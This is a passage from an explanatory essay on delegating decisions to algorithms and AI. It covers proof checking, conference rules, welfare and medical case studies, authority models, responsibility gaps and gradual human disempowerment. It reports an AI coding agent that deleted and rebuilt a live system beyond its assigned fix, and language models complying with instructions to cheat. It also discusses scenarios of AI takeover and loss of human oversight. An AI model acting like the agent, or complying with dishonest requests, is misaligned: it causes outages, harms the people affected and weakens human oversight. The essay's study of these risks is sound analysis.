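In practice, checking a proof independently also takes equipment. After AI agents at Anthropic wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the company asked Buzzard to look at it, but his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen the code run. Anthropic then lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check succeeded. In principle he didn't depend on Anthropic, since a university could rent such a machine, but few mathematicians have their own.

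### Thurston's argument for understanding

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, not to produce theorems, and that proofs are one means of doing so. His example was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a very large number of cases. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and could not learn this from the computation. In his view, doubts about whether the theorem was true had little to do with the controversy.

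He also had an example from his own career. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that within a few years other mathematicians had largely abandoned the subject. He thought this was partly because his papers recorded results without passing on the thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas and building the background that others needed. He proved fewer theorems himself, and the field grew.

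Some of the people who know Lean best share his concern. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it. When Math, Inc. used AI to complete a human team's project on packing spheres in higher dimensions, the team found it easier to throw the code away and start again than to clean it up. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, seems certain to be correct, but the written proof is "mostly incomprehensible". They also cite AI results that other mathematicians understood and built on, such as OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem in geometry, so the difficulty is not inherent in using AI.

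The obvious reply to Thurston is that a verified theorem is usable knowledge however anyone found it. Mathematicians have always cited theorems whose proofs they have not read, and many used the classification of finite simple groups this way. An algorithm designer who doesn't understand the Unique Games proof can still learn from the result which improvements are not worth looking for. Lean makes this kind of use safer. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library, based on a 7,500-page reference work in algebraic geometry, from which researchers and AI agents can import theorems into new proofs. An incomprehensible proof may also become clearer later. Gasarch (2026) mentions in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that his colleague Lance Fortnow asked another AI system, Claude, for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

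The reply works for people who only need to know that a theorem is true. It is much weaker for those who must choose the next problem or teach students to find proofs, because the statement of a theorem does little to help them do either. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that many correct but obscure results could drive such people out of a field. But he was describing one subject and one unusually productive man, and it is too early to know whether AI will have the same effect.

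### New rules for conferences and hiring

Institutions that used to judge papers have begun to test whether authors understand them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. For its 2027 meeting, the conference adopted these rules as an experiment:

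- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, where reviewers previously did not see them. All must be human and take responsibility for the paper.
- Submitted papers are public.
- An author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

Each of the two previous meetings received about 800 papers, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. The STOC list shows 1,665, so submissions doubled despite the limit of five, though there might have been even more without it. If the average video lasts 25 minutes, watching all of them once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee.

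The policy document says that reviewers evaluate the paper and not the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This gives authors a strong reason to prepare, but reviewers could also reject a good paper because the speaker is nervous. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, raises a concern about authors who are not native speakers of English. A recorded talk is also a limited test of understanding, since an author can rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question.

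Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, endorses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees should consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the ideas at a blackboard. The limit removes much of the reward for producing papers in bulk, but it could favour older candidates, who can still submit everything they wrote before the cut-off.

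Fortnow doubts that the usual sources of information will help committees much. Papers in his field list authors alphabetically, so the order does not show who did what. Candidates will word their statements about AI use carefully once committees start judging them on those statements, and AI now seems to write many recommendation letters. He suggests that an AI interviewer could test how well candidates know their own research, but suspects that computer science departments would feel "queasy" about letting AI do this.

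## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In these six cases, the systems that people understood least did the least harm. Nobody can explain how Transpara scores a mammogram, but a large trial supports its use. Mathematicians cannot yet follow many of the proofs that AI systems write, but a proof checker can verify them. Robodebt used simple division, and the Australian government used it to make unlawful demands on some 433,000 people. Australia has two rows in the table because its two systems differ so much. The Dutch row covers the childcare model, which did far more damage than Amsterdam's short pilot.

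| Case | Arrangement | Source of obscurity | Formal authority | Real authority | Could anyone check the results? | Who paid for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Program decided unless the debtor disproved the debt | Unpublished rule | Department | Ministers and senior officials who chose averaging | Yes, with old payslips | Recipients, then taxpayers |
| Aged-care tool | Program sets the level from assessors' answers | Equations missing from the published Rules | Assessment delegate | Those who set the formula and barred overrides | Poorly; nobody has published its accuracy | Older people given too little care |
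| Dutch childcare benefit | Model chose claims for staff to check | Staff saw neither score nor reason | Tax authority's staff | Model on selection; officials and judges on the size of the debt | Partly, but mostly for the claims it selected | Parents, then taxpayers |
| American risk scores | Program recommends | Secret formulas, lack of training | Judge | Mostly the judge | Only for people released | People jailed needlessly, victims of new crimes |
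| Uber suspensions | Software decided alone, the regulator found | Drivers told too little | Uber | Whoever at Uber set the triggers | By Uber, hardly by drivers | Drivers; also Uber, if the fine stands |
| Mammograms | Model chose who got a second reader | Scale of the model, secret code | Radiologists and the programme | Radiologists on recalls, model on second readings | Mostly, through tests and a cancer registry | Women with missed cancers or needless treatment |
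| Proofs | Checker rules on the steps | Length and difficulty | Mathematicians | Checker on the steps, people on the definitions | Yes, with the code and a big enough computer | Mainly researchers, in time and credit |

In most of these cases, an organisation chose to withhold a rule, an equation or the reason for a selection, and could have disclosed it without any advance in computer science. Medicine and mathematics differ from welfare in other ways. Both fields had strict habits of testing long before these systems arrived, and women could opt out of the Swedish screening trial, an option people on benefits did not have with Robodebt. The six well-documented cases are also not a fair sample, since a welfare program that works well does not lead to a royal commission.

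*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) uses the term "algorithmic externalities" for harms that fall on people who had no part in choosing a system. Most of the harms in the last column are of this kind, which helps to explain why bad systems last. A bank soon notices its losses when it lends to people who don't repay. The Dutch tax authority lost nothing at first when it wrongly withheld a parent's benefit, so it had no financial reason to review the decision.

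### Why real authority follows information

Aghion and Tirole built a mathematical model of how control passes from the person with the right to decide to whoever has the information. In a simplified version for the bank clerk, the best choice in a case is worth 1 to him and any other choice is worth 0. If he investigates for himself, he finds the best choice with probability E. This takes time and effort worth E²/2, so each extra bit of certainty takes more effort than the last. The scoring program has an answer with probability e, and when it does, that answer is the best choice for him with probability a. If the supplier built the program for a different kind of customer, a would be low.

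If the clerk finds the best choice, he uses it, whatever the program proposes. If he doesn't, he accepts the program's answer because he has nothing better. His expected payoff is

E + (1 − E)ea − E²/2

A little more investigation gains him 1 − ea, since the program would have given him a suitable answer anyway with probability ea. It costs him E. He does best to stop where the two are equal, at E = 1 − ea, so he checks less when he believes the program is better. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from any bank.

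| What the clerk believes | What is true | His checking (E) | Cases the program settles | Cases settled unsuitably | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, a = 0.9 | The same | 0.55 | 22.5% | 2% | 0.60 |
| e = 0.95, a = 0.9 | The same | 0.145 | 81% | 8% | 0.87 |
| e = 0.95, a = 0.9 | e = 0.95, a = 0.6 | 0.145 | 81% | 32% | 0.62 |
| e = 0.95, a = 0.6 | The same | 0.43 | 54% | 22% | 0.66 |

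When e rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of cases the program settles rises from less than a quarter to about four in five. The clerk keeps his right to decide throughout, and his payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.87, so giving up real authority can be sensible.

He does worse if he is wrong about a. If the program's answers suit him only 60% of the time and he believes the figure is 90%, he checks far too little and gets 0.62, when the right amount of checking would have given him 0.66. A partly understood system exposes him to this error because he can see how often it gives an answer, but not how often the answer is a good one.

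His own loss is only 0.04, because the effort he saves partly offsets what he loses by accepting bad answers. But 32% of cases are settled unsuitably, compared with 22% under proper checking. If those are wrongful refusals, the customers bear most of the harm, and a mistake that is serious for them may barely show up in the bank's results.

The supplier of a model partly determines how far a company can change the model's recommendations. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) notes that a company can rewrite its instructions to a commercial language model but cannot undo the values that the supplier trained into it. Park gave models 20 business decisions with two options each, and compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this kind of training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Some of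 this rigidity is useful, since few companies want a model that anyone can talk out of a safety rule. But managers who don't know where the model is rigid cannot tell whether a decision reflects their own judgement or one they inherited from the model.

Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify at once, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. A credit score is soft, and a formal proof is about as hard as information gets. In their model, even a supervisor who knows nothing has some power. If some proposals would be worse than doing nothing, she can refuse to approve any until the adviser supplies evidence that rules out the bad ones. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could have done this in *Loomis* by allowing the use of COMPAS only if its formula was disclosed.

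### Where the model fits badly

In Aghion and Tirole's original model, the adviser also decides how hard to work, and works less when the supervisor is likely to overrule him. That matters for human subordinates but not for a finished program, so the version above holds e fixed. The model also assumes that the clerk always knows whether he has found the best choice, which is a more serious limit because real people are often wrong about this. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, for example, overrode a program that was more accurate than they were.

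Radiologists can make a similar mistake. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists. Those with an AI tool did about as well, on average, as those without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. They gave too much weight to their own judgement and treated the tool's output as independent evidence when it often rested on the same information as theirs. So people give a machine real authority only if they believe it is more reliable than their own judgement.

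The clerk in the model also benefits from his own checking, whereas employees often check for someone else's benefit. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to this situation. The employer gains from a good decision, but the employee does the investigating. As the machine improves, the employee tries less hard because his work is less likely to matter. In one version, an employee working alone always investigates fully. Suppose his choices are worth 0.90 to the employer. If the employer adds a machine that finds the best choice half the time and gives it the final say, the employee halves his effort and the employer's payoff falls to 0.725. An employer might reasonably prefer a less reliable machine, or none. The clerk, by contrast, can never lose from a better program as long as he knows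 how good it is.

Paying people to stay alert becomes expensive when errors are rare, as Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains, drawing on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Suppose a careful review costs an employee $5 worth of effort, and the firm pays him a bonus for each error he catches. The bonus has to exceed $50 if one result in ten is wrong, and $5,000 if one in a thousand is. Firms may overpay for supervision or lose it without noticing.

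There is some direct evidence of the effect. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with worse AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, people who use AI agents at work describe something similar. They adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, roughly as the model predicts. One became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

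AI reviewers can make the same error as a clerk who overestimates how reliable a machine is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which one AI model checked another's drafts and could look up as many as nine sources to verify them. When the researchers told it that 3% of the drafts contained errors, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate, which was 30%. It corrected every wrong figure whose source it looked up, so it missed errors only when it did not check the source. The experiment did not test people, but it isolates the effect of a false belief about reliability better than a workplace study could.

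### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

Matthias (2004) introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the maker is responsible for defects. A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this and the building's owner did not cause it, so Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame anyone.

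He limits the argument in a way that excludes much of the evidence here. He notes that people can inspect and correct the rules in a rule-based system but can only test a neural network from outside. Robodebt applied a rule that officials had chosen. The Dutch tax authority's staff could have added up any parent's score. Even the Swedish trial used a fixed version of Transpara, and the researchers could measure its overall performance.

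The closest fit is a single missed cancer that nobody could have predicted. Matthias discusses a similar example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this meant more false alarms. He argues that it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if the program's limits were clearly known beforehand, and he adds that society chose to accept the risk for the benefits. Here he concedes a good deal to his critics, because he identifies a human choice behind the harm.

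Critics reply that there is no gap, since somebody always chose to deploy the system. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that whenever a machine seems to decide something, people have already chosen its objectives, its limits and the actions it can take. This reply is convincing for Robodebt and Uber, where people chose the method and could have stopped using it.

It is less convincing for the missed cancer. A screening programme that uses the model on the evidence of a large trial does nothing wrong, and it is not to blame when the model misses one cancer. It may still owe the woman an explanation and compensation. Matthias himself points out that societies share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance. The gap is therefore real but narrow, because it concerns blame and not accountability, and an institution can appeal to it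 only after testing the system properly.

### The moral crumple zone and the accountability sink

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) worried about the opposite outcome, in which blame lands on the wrong person. In what she called a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Medsker and Virmani give an example from Amazon. In December 2025 its coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service, instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That was a human mistake, but Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes did not cover AI agents, and the engineer had no chance to step in.

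In the six cases, front-line staff appear to have received little blame. The Robodebt inquiry criticised ministers and senior officials, and the Dutch inquiry criticised parliament and the courts as well. In Kentucky, recommendations even seem to have shielded judges from blame. The people who most resembled Elish's crumple zone were outside the institution, such as the welfare recipients who had to disprove Robodebt's calculations. Her idea may still describe many workplaces, since employers seldom discipline clerks in public. It is most likely to apply to people who sign results they cannot change, such as the aged-care delegates.

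*The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), by Dan Davies, describes an "accountability sink", a procedure that absorbs blame so that it reaches nobody. The aged-care assessor, the delegate and the department can each point to a rule or to somebody else, and all may be telling the truth.

Of the three ideas, this one fits the government cases best. It also allows for a remedy, because people build these arrangements and a court or inquiry can undo them. The EU's highest court did so for credit scores in the SCHUFA ruling. A Canadian tribunal did so on a small scale in 2024, in a case that Medsker and Virmani recount. Air Canada's chatbot had given Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him C$812.

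### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the first two, participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

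- They wrote a rule stating which number to report for each roll. About 75% were honest.
- They chose one of three sets of example reports, ranging from honest to fully dishonest, to train the machine. About 50% were honest.
- They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15% were honest.

Of the participants who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. People asked for the dishonest act more often when they could state it less explicitly, probably because they could then avoid thinking of themselves as cheats. The stakes were tiny, but the participants who used the dial knew they were choosing between accuracy and profit.

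In the next experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for people and those written for models. When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25–40% of such requests across this task and a second one about tax, although refusing cost them money. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

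All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The finding about people's requests is more likely to last, because it does not depend on how a particular model behaves. It also suggests a drawback of removing staff from a process. If a department head tells a hundred officers to demand money without evidence, some will object, as Colleen Taylor did over Robodebt, and officers who must approve each debt can also withhold their approval. Nothing in the record shows that the officials behind Robodebt automated it to avoid such refusals.

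### What separated the better cases from the worse

In the better cases, people could check the results without relying on the institution's goodwill. Sweden's cancer registry and Lean's proof checker both work independently of the people whose results they test. It was not enough that Robodebt's rule could be checked in principle, because outsiders could not see it.

Institutions also need to learn about both kinds of error, which bail judges cannot do and the Dutch tax authority did only partly. Feedback is most useful when it shows which kinds of case a machine handles badly, because staff can then focus their checks on those cases, as Cachon recommends. In the clerk's model, he would have a separate value of a for each type of customer.

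The value of letting people override the machine varied across the cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) calls human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Medsker and Virmani add that the person needs enough time, and authority that is built into the system, not just written in a policy. The Swedish radiologists met most of these conditions and the aged-care delegates met almost none. But freedom to override helped in Dane County and mostly did harm in the mid-Atlantic city. An override is valuable where the person has information that the machine lacks, and an institution can learn where that is true only by recording what happens after each override.

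People affected by a decision must also be able to contest it before a body that is willing to rule against the institution and able to change more than one case. For years the highest Dutch court sided with the tax authority, and Australian debtors who went to the tribunal could win only their own cases. Moffatt won easily because his loss was small and clear, a single chatbot had caused it, and a tribunal could hear him. Uber's drivers waited six years for a decision on automated suspensions. A successful appeal corrects one result, but when a program has made the same mistake in 400,000 cases, someone must be able to order its owner to change the program.

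## Whether many small delegations add up to a loss of human control

In most of the six cases, somebody eventually stepped in. Australia's government gave up income averaging, Amsterdam cancelled its model and a regulator fined Uber. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which such corrections stop working, even though no machine seizes power and each delegation looks sensible to the people who make it. This danger grows as machines get better, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned against ceding authority to machines too incompetent to hold it.

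### Why institutions serve people at all

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer institutions without trying, because institutions need people to run. A company pays wages because it needs workers, and the workers' spending determines what companies make. In the United States consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

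Competition then pushes institutions to delegate more. A firm that has staff check every decision will lose business to a rival that lets a capable machine decide, and a government that relies on slower human planners may fall behind its neighbours. Expectations speed this up, because if students and employers expect machines to take over a job, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the machines harder to do without.

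People lose leverage over institutions that no longer need them. Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 of its revenue from workers. A strike by half of them costs it $40. If AI companies later supply $80 and workers $20, the same strike costs $10. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil states, whose rulers can live on oil money and respond less to their citizens. Automation also removes staff who might refuse an order, such as the officers who checked welfare files before Robodebt.

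People could grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In a more severe outcome, machines would outbid them for land and energy, and some people would be unable to afford necessities in a booming economy.

### How the economy, culture and the state could weaken together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If machines take people's jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax, as tobacco companies did for decades against smoking rules.

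Culture matters because it shapes what people ask of companies and governments. In the past, ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with them, but AI systems can now write, spread and respond to ideas too. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would imitate Sydney when given a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily. A state could regulate such material, but that would give officials more power over what citizens read and believe.

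The steps differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Historical, but scholars dispute how much it explains |
| Competition and cost reward replacing people | Partly observed, though often only for particular tasks |
| Machines can replace people in nearly all work | Conjecture; earlier automation created new jobs |
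| Institutions become less responsive when they need people less | Inferred mainly from oil states |
| Failures spread between institutions faster than they are corrected | Each link has precedents, but the overall direction is conjecture |
| The loss becomes permanent | Conjecture |

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, and the evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, schools and army, so it doesn't test the extreme case of a state that doesn't need its people.

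### Rule by procedures that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that a state that governed by algorithm might lose its right to rule even if it treated people well. He held that good results alone do not make a public decision procedure legitimate, because the people it governs should also be able to understand it and take part in it. He modelled the argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, that knowing better does not by itself give someone authority over others. Danaher considered resisting such systems, which would mean giving up their benefits, and accommodating them, for instance by adding human reviewers. He doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

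Danaher's objection would apply to Australia's aged-care tool even if the tool assigned every applicant exactly the right level of care, because applicants could neither understand the decision nor influence it. A trial like the Swedish one on mammograms could not resolve this objection, because it measures results.

Seth Lazar, another philosopher, writes about "automatic authorities". *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on his work to describe how automated systems shape what people may know and do, especially when institutions use them to rank applicants or ration services. Such authority often begins before anyone decides a case, when a designer turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. Lazar thinks this power requires justification of what it is used for, how it is exercised and who holds it. He therefore thinks the political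 community, as well as the person concerned, is owed explanations. For example, a bank may tell a customer why she scored 540 without justifying this way of scoring borrowers to the public.

Few citizens can follow tax law or interest-rate policy, so the argument may also count against ordinary government. One answer is that some people do understand tax law, and a citizen can hire one or vote for a party that employs them. There may be no such expert for a large learned model, so the argument is strongest against systems that nobody understands.

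### AI as a normal technology

The best-known opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. A laboratory may double a model's abilities in a year while hospitals and ministries take ten years to reorganise around it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

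They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They oppose drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and would instead make society better at absorbing shocks.

Slow adoption would give institutions time to find mistakes, as Amsterdam did, but it would only delay the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which needs no sudden jump in ability. The main disagreement is about whether institutions will keep needing people. In an online note, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over any work that someone can specify as a task, and that people will do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it leaves points where people can supervise the whole process. However, people may not be able to use those points.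 Australia's assessment delegates had a supervisory role but no right to refuse a result.

Another reply, from economics, is that people can keep control through ownership and voting. Machines own nothing, so their earnings belong to shareholders, pension funds and governments. Owners can replace a company's managers, and voters can tax its profits. Retired people, for example, do little paid work and cannot threaten to strike, but governments protect their pensions because they vote and own property.

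Kulveit and colleagues respond with an example from Beren Millidge: England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owning the old sources of wealth does not secure control over the new ones. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people and many stayed rich, so the example supports the mild version of the argument better than the severe one. Pensioners are also imperfect evidence for the other side, since the states that pay them still depend on younger workers. The economic reply is also more reassuring for owners than for everyone else. Humans would still be in charge if a few thousand shareholders controlled the machines, but most people would have no part in that control.

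### How each side reads the progress of 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. He introduced the speech in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), where he pointed to AI working at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously, and wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the wider outlook behind such statements. People who hold this outlook expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, which would quickly produce superintelligence and then transform the world much faster than electricity did.

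Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code by September. According to Narayanan, software output has not exploded and engineers have not become obsolete, though people had expected both. Companies release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

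Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In his note he writes that a fully closed loop of this kind could end human control, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power. So he and Clark disagree more about how close the danger is than about what would be dangerous.

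The year's results in mathematics show that AI's abilities can advance very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that adoption will be slow. British financial firms still rarely let AI agents act alone, which fits that claim. Mathematicians may have accepted AI's work sooner because a proof checker made it easy to verify. If so, better ways of checking results could speed up adoption elsewhere, and the slow spread of past technologies would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

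### Evidence from chatbot users

The largest study of disempowerment so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that risked leading users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, appeared to send the text word for word, and came back for the next message.

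A smaller Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each danger, so that the researchers did not have to read private conversations. The most common severe danger, a distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe danger of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

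These figures mostly measure potential harm. A doctor could disempower a patient who relies on her, but usually helps him. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against his own values in 0.018%. Some of these users later wrote that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since most people who regret following advice don't tell the chatbot.

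The ratings are uncertain too. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a weak test because the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about 0.05% of conversations, or about two-thirds of the reported rate. The study covers one company's product for one week. Two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

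In separate data from users who rated their conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps because different people were leaving ratings. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average. That finding matters most for the larger argument because it suggests that companies competing for users may have a reason to offer help that weakens users' judgement. But Sharma and colleagues did not study institutions, and letting Claude write personal messages such as love letters does not reduce a person's influence over her government.

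### What the surveyed experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own (the Delphi method). The survey covered 24 risks over the next five years, and experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about.

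The average estimate was an 18% chance that AI would concentrate power and wealth with catastrophic results if governments and companies carried on as usual, and an 11% chance with practical countermeasures. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The survey is weak evidence for a gradual loss of human control. A small group that used AI to dominate everyone else would count as concentrated power, but humans would still be in control. A $100 billion loss is also far short of permanent disempowerment. Some participants volunteered, so the sample may over-represent worried people, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey does show that many people who study AI risks regard the distribution of power as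 a serious problem for this decade.

### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, said in a lecture at Harvard that there was a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over the running of society. He said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his audience to reject the consensus, and published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence and hoped it would be kind.

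Mills (2026) then reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed. She also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

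Supporters of handing decisions to machines argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes little sense for people to insist on driving, and that the same applies to other decisions. But Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants people to have agency over the future and has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

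Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios stood by its story. Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed this criticism, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. All of these men had commercial reasons to reassure the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, points out that Anthropic had listed its shares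 the week before.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, but less so for public decisions. Australia's aged-care tool performs the task of classifying an applicant, which also determines how much help she gets. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans can lose control through thousands of such tasks without anyone choosing to hand over government. If they are right, Amodei, Altman and Wang could all sincerely oppose a handover while selling products that bring it about.

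### What would count for or against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes. The first two mainly measure automation, which both sides expect to increase, so it would be more informative to track how institutions behave once they need people less.

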